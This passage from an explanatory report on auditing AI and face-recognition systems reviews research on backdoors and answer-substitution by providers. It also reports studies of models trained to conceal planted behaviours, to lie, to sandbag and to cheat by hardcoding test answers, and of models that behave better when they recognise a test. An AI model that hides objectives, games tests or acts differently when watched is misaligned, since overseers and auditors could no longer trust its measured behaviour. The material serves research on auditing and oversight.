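The ways an attacker can install an unbreakable backdoor are also limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, an auditor with full access and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule too. The attacker therefore can't make the rule too hard for the auditor to learn without also making it too hard for the model. This helps an auditor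 who has already collected examples of the trigger, for instance after an incident, but not one who is unaware that a backdoor exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. The provider could prove that it carried out an agreed training procedure correctly, but producing the proof takes much more work than training, and the method is hard to apply when the client is also paying for the provider's expertise. The client could train the model a little further, although some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the client knows roughly how large the trigger is, but too much noise would make the tool useless for honest applicants.

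### Honest updates and the life of a finding

Most providers who change a system are trying to improve it. Requiring the new model to repeat every audited answer would hinder them, because with enough well-chosen questions, the requirement would prevent almost any change to the model. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) instead ask which updates would preserve the audited property, such as the gap between men and women.

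In Ajarra and Basu's framework, the provider declares the kinds of model it may switch to, for example any random forest of a certain size. The auditor estimates the current tool's gap from a sample of its decisions, then looks for models of the declared kind with the same gap, up to a tolerance ε. These models are called the prospect class. A weak audit has to find one of them, and a strong audit has to find them all. If no declared model matches the current gap, the auditor compares against the closest one, so a poorly chosen declaration can preserve a different finding from the one the auditor made.

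Suppose the only planned update to the imaginary hiring tool is a new cut-off score. The current cut-off is 60 and the gap is about four points. With the bell curves described earlier, any whole-number cut-off from 58 to 67 keeps the gap within half a point of its audited value, so those cut-offs belong to the prospect class. A cut-off of 50 falls outside the class because it removes the gap, which means a finding can lapse because the tool has become fairer.

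Preserving one measure can also make another worse. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 67 hardly changes the percentage-point gap between men's and women's chances of advancing, but it lowers a woman's chance from about 82% of a man's to about 64%. An employer that had to report the ratio of selection rates would need a new audit for this update, even though it was approved in advance under the percentage-point audit.

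The number of decisions an auditor needs depends on how much freedom the provider wants to change its model. For a weak audit of a shortlist of ten replacement models, with a tolerance of two points and 95% confidence, Ajarra and Basu's upper bound is about 330,000 decisions. For a shortlist of 1,000, the bound rises to about 540,000. These are worst-case figures, and an audit of ten similar models would probably need far fewer.

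If the declared class is infinite, the required sample size depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the class's SP dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of group treatment it can produce. The sample has to grow at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². With a tolerance of one percentage point and a dimension of 1,000, that is on the order of ten million decisions, or ten years of the hiring tool's applications. Ajarra and Basu also prove that classes with unlimited flexibility can't be audited this way. Real neural networks have a finite number of weights, so the impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to them, but the sample they require may still be impractically large.

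An audit's finding therefore doesn't stay valid for a fixed number of months. New York requires a bias audit done within the past year, but a provider could replace the model the day after the audit. The finding remains valid as long as the mix of applicants stays much the same and the system either doesn't change or changes only to a model in the prospect class. If the provider makes an undeclared change, the auditor has to measure again.

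Ajarra and Basu tested the framework on COMPAS and a small set of student records, using a finite sample of possible replacement models. They suggest applying it to language models, which change often, but leave that for future work.

### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Cryptography can replace some of the auditor's trust in the provider. Before the audit, the provider can publish a short code that commits it to the model's weights, just as it can commit to a list of answers. If it later uses different weights in a proof, they won't match the code.

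A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "the committed model gives these answers on these 2,000 applications, and the gap is four points". The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights. Like a secure enclave, this protects a provider that fears leaks. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 review of earlier work includes a zero-knowledge method for proving that a decision tree was trained fairly, and another for certifying fairness on data that arrive while a system is in use.

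The amount of computation is the main obstacle for large models, because the proof has to cover the model's calculations. A language model with ten billion weights typically performs about ten billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it reads, or about five trillion for a 500-word application. Godinot and colleagues warn that zero-knowledge methods may add significant computation, but give no figure for large models. Running a model on encrypted applications also adds substantial computation and often requires changes to the model. Secure hardware avoids some of this work, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer.

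*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to reduce the auditor's work in checking a measured rate. Suppose the provider claims that its tool advances 20% of applicants. The auditor must accept the claim if it is within one percentage point of the truth and reject it if it is off by more than two. The gap between these thresholds, g, is 0.01. The provider evaluates on the order of 1/g² records, or 10,000, and the auditor checks on the order of 1/g, or 100.

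The simplest version is a spot check. The auditor selects the 10,000 records, the provider returns a result for each, and the auditor re-evaluates some of them at random. To shift the average by one percentage point, the provider has to falsify at least 1% of the results. Each check then has at least a 1% chance of finding a false result, so about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider. At a minute each, these checks take the auditor five hours.

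In a more elaborate version, the provider sends only the total. The auditor asks for the totals of the two halves, picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues until it reaches a single record it can check. If the first total is false, the total of at least one half must be false too, and the provider can't predict which half the auditor will pick at each step. When g is very small, this can reduce how much data the provider has to send, but Couteau and colleagues call the saving modest.

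The same method can verify a demographic parity gap by checking four rates: the shares of all applicants who are men, who are women, who are men and advance, and who are women and advance. It also works when the provider's markers and the auditor's disagree somewhat, as long as g is more than twice their average disagreement. If their scores differ by two points on average, g has to exceed four points.

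With real applicants, the auditor still needs to collect on the order of 1/g² records. Couteau and colleagues prove that no interaction with the provider can reduce this number, except when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a public program generates the applications instead, the auditor only needs to generate and check about 1/g of them. A lottery draw held after the provider fixes the model can select the records, and many auditors can then reuse the provider's evaluations.

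The weakness of generated data is that the proof covers invented applicants. Suppose no type of application is more than one percentage point too common or too rare in the generated data compared with the real data. The overall selection rate could then be wrong by up to one point. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated applicants, the mathematical limit on the error is 50 points, because nearly all of the mismatch could fall on that group.

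Even a flawless proof doesn't show that the provider uses the committed model on real applicants. The provider could prove a claim about one model and run another, or keep the model and change the cut-off. It could attach a proof to every real decision, but it would then have to generate a million proofs a year. Without those proofs, the auditor needs separate evidence, such as tests of which model a service is running. Couteau and colleagues assume the model is fixed before the audit, and any change to the model, the data generator or the scoring rule requires a new certificate.

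A proof also can't show that the auditor chose the right metric. The hiring tool's provider could correctly prove that men and women get the same average score, without revealing the model's weights, even though the four-point gap remained.

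## Controlled experiments in which the right answer is known

An auditor who passes a real hiring tool seldom finds out whether the verdict was right. If no scandal follows, the tool may be fair, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found. Researchers can measure an auditor's accuracy in a laboratory by planting the flaws themselves. Suppose they build 100 versions of a hiring tool, give 50 of them a large gap in results between men and women, and don't tell the auditor which ones. If the auditor flags 40 of the flawed versions and 5 of the sound ones, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. An auditor who flagged 45 of 100 tools on the market couldn't calculate either rate without knowing which tools were actually flawed.

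Researchers who know the right answers can also repeat the exercise with one thing changed, such as the number of queries or the kind of access, and see how much better the auditor does.

### How much access, data and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources at once: access (from the model's outputs to its hidden layers), data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power (the size of the auditor's own model). They trained a probe, a small neural network, to take the place of a human auditor and reach a finding from the evidence available. They ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random choices to separate the effect of each resource from chance.

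| Task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect a lie | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

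For the first task, the researchers trained classifiers on invented data and rewarded or penalised a gap during training, so that the true gaps varied widely. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. A real auditor wouldn't have the probe's advantage of learning from 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps.

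In the second task, an imaginary provider sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When the probe was given only yes-or-no decisions, its AUROC for distinguishing substituted answers from honest ones stayed at about 0.50, the level of chance, regardless of how much data or computing power it had. This fits the mathematical result that decisions alone can't reveal whether a provider has changed them.

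Access to the model's internal numbers improved detection, but not enough to make it reliable. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 to the AUROC. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. These gains brought the AUROC to about 0.69, although the average includes probes that had seen only one query per model. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains the most information about what the model really received. Detection also depends on how skilfully the provider cheats. With cruder substitutes, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. The researchers didn't test a provider that also forged the internal numbers, which they expect to be harder than changing an answer.

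The third task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for instance that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model also receives an instruction, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe.

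| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

Probes given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 for probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. That advantage came largely from Qwen. The two kinds of probe scored about the same on Gemma, and on Mistral the extra transcripts helped more than access to the hidden layer. The probes without hidden layers could still use the probabilities of the words in each reply. Probes given only the text of 3,000 transcripts averaged 0.86. Adding more hidden layers after the first raised scores by 0.01 or less on average, and making the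 probe 25 times larger raised them by at most 0.035.

Even with an AUROC of 0.98, the probe can raise many false alarms. If its scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves with the same spread, an auditor who sets the threshold to catch 90% of the lies will also flag about 5% of the honest replies. The judge model in the earlier chatbot example had the same error rates, which led to a reported failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate was 2%.

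The more serious weakness was that the probes did poorly on other kinds of lie when Goyal and colleagues tested them without retraining. In these transcripts, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately chose a wrong option, or described its own character falsely. With full access and the most data, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to an average of 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong-option lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie at every level of hidden-layer access.

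A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. On Llama, they did best with the false self-descriptions, where the unseen instruction can also tell the model to lie. A shop's chatbot could misstate the refund policy without being instructed to, so an auditor couldn't use a probe like this one to report that the chatbot is honest.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate, so that a provider that won't reveal its model's internals supplies more data instead. This trade looks favorable to the auditor if the audit is measuring the gap between two groups. If the audit is looking for lies, the value of the trade depends on the model. The extra data would be worthless for detecting substituted answers if the auditor saw only decisions.

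### Searching for behaviour that nobody has named

In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem: they trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send queries failed.

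This result doesn't establish that access made the difference, because only one team went without it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result also doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs. Another exercise from 2025 also suggests that access helps, though. Taylor and colleagues planted models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them.

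People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

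The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods. With 14 behaviours, that gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

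With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using a wide variety of openings written by a second model. The gain came from that variety, because the same technique without the second model did no better than chat. The tool needs only black-box access, but it requires more control over the input than a chat window gives. A provider could give an auditor that control without revealing any weights.

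Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The worst tool adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

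The agent also failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The same tool helped in other cases. On one model, the agent found a planted opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with this tool, and 15 with either of two black-box tools.

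Even 58% is a generous success rate, because the agent had ten guesses and knew that there was something to find. An auditor of real systems also has to be able to report that nothing is wrong, but every model in the main experiment had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

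The success rate in *AuditBench* varied with how researchers planted the flaw. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in both. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tried a new auditing tool only on the easy models would have greatly overestimated it.

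Nobody knows which combination is closest to a flaw that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a natural flaw may develop gradually and affect much more of it. But planted flaws can also be harder to find, because the researchers trained these models specifically to resist questioning. A hiring tool that learned a bias from past decisions has had no such training, and counting its decisions by group is enough to reveal the gap.

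The small size of some of the models is also a problem. The classifiers that Goyal and colleagues used for the first two tasks take five inputs and have 865 adjustable numbers each. The reason that data matter most for a gap between groups applies to a model of any size. The figures for substituted answers are less certain to hold for larger models, since a hidden layer of 32 numbers may behave quite differently from one with thousands. *AuditBench* used a much larger model, but its main results come from a single model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the tools.

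### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and will miss rare failures outside those guesses. White-box access lets the auditor calculate an input that makes the system fail, using gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in any part of the input.

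They also point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't tell which part of a system did what. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked its reply, and the difference matters if the provider later changes the filter. An auditor who can train the model a little further can check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that the developer taught it not to share. They think a weak audit may be worse than none because it can increase public trust without good reason.

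White-box access could also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Examples of balanced answers prove little. Casper and colleagues regard it as stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander if a classifier can't predict from its activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. But the classifier may simply be a poor one. The lie-detection probes scored near chance on some kinds of lie even though the lies were there.

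Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum but leave open when an auditor needs more. They value it partly because the same tests work whatever the system's internal design, and because it poses less risk to the provider. The main disagreement is between auditors and companies, over what a provider should have to hand over.

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The worry about leaks is reasonable, but it isn't specific to white-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train copies of a model.

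Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The provider could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so that the weights never leave them. Auditors could work on the provider's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in finance. They argue that with these measures, auditors might pose less of a risk than the provider's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They concede that certain internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes over individual requests, and that how to design a secure but flexible interface is still a research problem.

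The 2026 experiments suggest that each side's claims hold only for some kinds of audit. Casper and colleagues are right about tampering, which an auditor who sees only decisions can't detect. To audit for a gap between groups, an auditor would do better to use its bargaining power to get the employer's records than the model's weights. *AuditBench* shows that an auditor can have access to a model's internals and still not know how to use them, so a law that guaranteed white-box access wouldn't by itself produce better audits.

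Confidentiality is also a weaker reason for companies to refuse all access to a model's internals, because this kind of audit needs only a small part of them. In the lie-detection task, nearly all of the benefit came from one hidden layer, whose activations the researchers averaged over each reply and compressed to 256 numbers. A provider could share such a summary without handing over the model, although someone would first need to check what it revealed.

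### Models that recognise tests

Planted-flaw experiments measure whether an auditor can find behaviour that the model displays during the audit, not whether the model behaves the same way afterwards. In 2024 Cen and Alur described the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds for a program that computes the same score from the same application whoever sends it, as long as the provider doesn't interfere. The claim is less safe for a language model, whose answer can depend on anything in the text that suggests a test. For example, if an auditor builds 3,000 CVs from 30 templates, the repetition is a clue that the CVs are part of a test.

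Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts from both and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

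These scores depend on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions could change a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, and that how much a transcript seemed like a test depended on which model wrote the replies. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble any one provider's traffic. They also asked the models directly, so they measured what the models can recognise when prompted, not how often they do so unprompted.

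If an AI agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests won't correct the error in the results. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. An auditor will measure a violation rate of about 1%, however many tests they run.

There is some evidence that current models behave this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on Anthropic's models in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

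Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Some apparently unsafe behaviour in tests may therefore come from misreading the task.

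An auditor who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell which way to correct the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic's reporting has this gap. The company examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

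Anthropic could produce even the 43% figure only because it has access to its own model's internals. An outside auditor with black-box access could follow the advice of Li and colleagues and report how recognisable each test is alongside its result, which would at least warn readers. To find out how far the result is off, the auditor would have to compare the tests with similar decisions from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, which would require the provider's records.

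## Measurements of systems in use by state laboratories and researchers

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what an examination should find, but the model is usually one that nobody uses. With face recognition, examiners can test commercial products against known answers, because they can record in advance whether two photographs show the same person. The American and British measurement institutes, NIST and NPL, have both tested products this way.

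### NIST's face recognition tests

Developers voluntarily submit their programs to NIST, which runs them on photographs it doesn't release. NIST's list of reports on the tests goes back to 1999. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the former Face Recognition Vendor Test is now two programmes, one for identifying people and one for other analysis of face images, such as estimating age.

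Face recognition software compares two photographs, computes a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the user sets. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A one-to-one system checks a single claim of identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in their passport. A one-to-many system searches a database for a match to an unknown face.

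In 2019 NIST published facial recognition test results by age, sex, and race or country of birth. It had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million images of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) found that false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. People often quote the range of 10 to 100 as if it applied to both kinds of error.

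How much a factor of 100 matters depends on the use. Suppose a system falsely matches two strangers once in 100 million comparisons in one group and once in a million in another. At a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, both rates are tiny. In a search of 10 million photographs, the first rate gives a false match in about one search in ten, while the second gives about ten false matches per search.

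The algorithms also differed widely from one another. NIST reported that most showed demographic differences. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, emphasises that the differences were "undetectable" in the most accurate ones. Both statements can be true, so a buyer needs the result for the product and version it plans to use.

NIST still runs the tests, and companies still advertise their rankings. Idemia, a French supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most one-to-many scenarios, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, of how the error rates of one-to-one algorithms vary by age, sex and race. In a presentation with results up to 2026, Patrick Grother, a co-author of the 2019 report, describes broad and lasting gains in accuracy but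 lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

### Live cameras and the match threshold

NIST tests the algorithm, but the police also need to know how well it works with their cameras, in their crowds and at the threshold they have chosen. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured this for NPL on NEC's NeoFace software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using.

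In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, most of them from agencies that supply extras, went to five police deployments in London and Cardiff. They walked past the cameras in the ordinary crowd and had a barcode scanned after each pass, so NPL knew who had gone by and when. NPL later replayed the video through the software with a watchlist of about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people, so any alert on a volunteer was false. In a second run, NPL added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, so any pass without an alert was a miss. The custody photographs could have included some of the volunteers, which would have made a correct match look false, so NPL checked six suspiciously close matches and removed four people from the watchlist.

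Each row of the table is based on about 4,000 passes in each run.

| Match threshold | Passes correctly recognised | Passes with a false alert | Volunteers with a false alert (Asian / Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56 identifies more of the people on the watchlist but also produces false alerts, mostly for Black people, who made 29% of the passes. Whether the software is biased therefore depends on the threshold, which an auditor has to specify.

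The watchlist was many times larger than any the police had used, because NPL wanted enough false alerts to study. The false alert rate falls roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist. With slightly looser settings for which faces to process, the software recognised 89% of passes at a threshold of 0.60 and gave a false alert on 0.30%. Mansfield divided this rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000, which came to 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. At that rate, there would be about six false alerts in a crowd of 35,000, NPL's estimate for one day on Oxford Street.

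Mansfield concluded that the system was equitable at 0.60 and above. One of the study's criteria was that any difference between groups was not statistically significant, which is a weak criterion when there are few errors. At 0.60 only six volunteers had a false alert, and none was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the six would be white is about 0.55⁶, or 3%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the counts. But Mansfield's estimates for a watchlist of 10,000 also suggest a difference, with a false match in about 1 in 4,300 searches for Black men and fewer than 1 in 10,000 for white men. A better summary would be that false alerts were rare at 0.60 and that the study was too small to show whether they were evenly spread across groups.

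On the busiest day of the street test, the system also recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm less often than taller ones (on 77% of their passes, compared with 91%), probably because other people hid the shorter ones from the camera. The algorithm had little to do with this difference. When NPL gave the same software still photographs of the volunteers to search for, it put the right person first every time, so an audit that tested only the model would have missed the problem.

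Records from real deployments are useful too, but they can't replace such a test. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts at a threshold of 0.60, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the British Parliament's science office. These alerts don't show how many wanted people walked past undetected. The error rate also depends on the denominator. In a five-month trial, police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, which is about one for every 150,000 faces or one for every 14 arrests. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

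A threshold can't be carried from one product to another, because each algorithm computes its scores differently. Critics say Essex Police used a threshold from a different product. The force said it would set its cameras at 0.6 or above to keep false alerts even between groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that this figure came from NPL's study of NeoFace, while Essex uses software from another company, Corsight. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the data protection regulator, notes that the force paused its live cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks. In March 2026 NPL published a test of Corsight's software on the volunteers' data from 2022.

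### The national database search

After a crime, British police also compare faces from security camera or phone pictures with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used its 2022 photographs to test the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not. In the second set, any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

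| Match threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

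At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which suggests that a single white volunteer produced all of that group's false matches. There is still no doubt that a large difference exists, since chance alone would produce one like it less than once in a thousand tests.

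A higher threshold removes the false matches, but the software then misses people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.90 it found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. In this test 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise, but the real database has about a hundred times as many photographs, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

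A false match directly affects someone in the database, whom the police may start to treat as a suspect and who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the unknown person in the picture. The number of people affected in each group therefore depends on whose pictures the police submit. NPL recalculated its results for a mix of pictures that matched arrest figures, at a threshold of 0.70. White men then became the largest group among the top false candidates, at 29%, and NPL correctly pointed out that the mix of pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But the risk remained unequal. White men made up 69% of the arrests in those figures, while Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates.

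### What police and ministers did with the result

Face search had been part of the database since 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and the police had used the tested generation of the software since an upgrade in 2021. They run about 25,000 searches a month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

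*Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the later dates. NPL shared its first findings with the department in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report that December. At 25,000 searches a month, the police would have run about half a million searches between the first findings and publication. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in the week before publication, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

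Wilding and Boffey found that the National Police Chiefs' Council had earlier ordered forces to use a higher threshold, after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and within about a month the order no longer applied.

Whether the complaint was justified depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which NPL's test can't establish. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the share of true matches found by only seven percentage points, which suggests that most of the lost leads were false. But NPL's pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. A true match from blurred security camera footage may score far lower, in which case the police did lose suspects. Forces could find out by recording which leads later proved right.

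The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office disclosed that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In NPL's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false match rates differ widely between groups. The Home Office described this as a problem in "a limited set of circumstances".

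Version 5.5 was also out of date. Cognitec was already selling version 5.9 and said later versions had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. This is the risk Grother warns about. When police search with an old algorithm, NIST's rankings of newer ones don't show how well it works on the people they are searching for.

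The Home Office bought replacement software from Idemia, which National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the same volunteers. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the software found everyone it should have found, with no false matches in any group. This is a large improvement on the old software, but the photographs may now be too easy to reveal remaining faults. The dataset also includes only 111 Black volunteers. By the 3/n rule, finding no false matches for 111 people is compatible with false matches for up to 2.7% of Black people in a database of that size.

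Ministers have defended the searches mainly by saying that trained people check every match. NPL's test didn't include those checks, so the defence needed separate evidence, and the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of press coverage. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which are much worse than the ones NPL used. The inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

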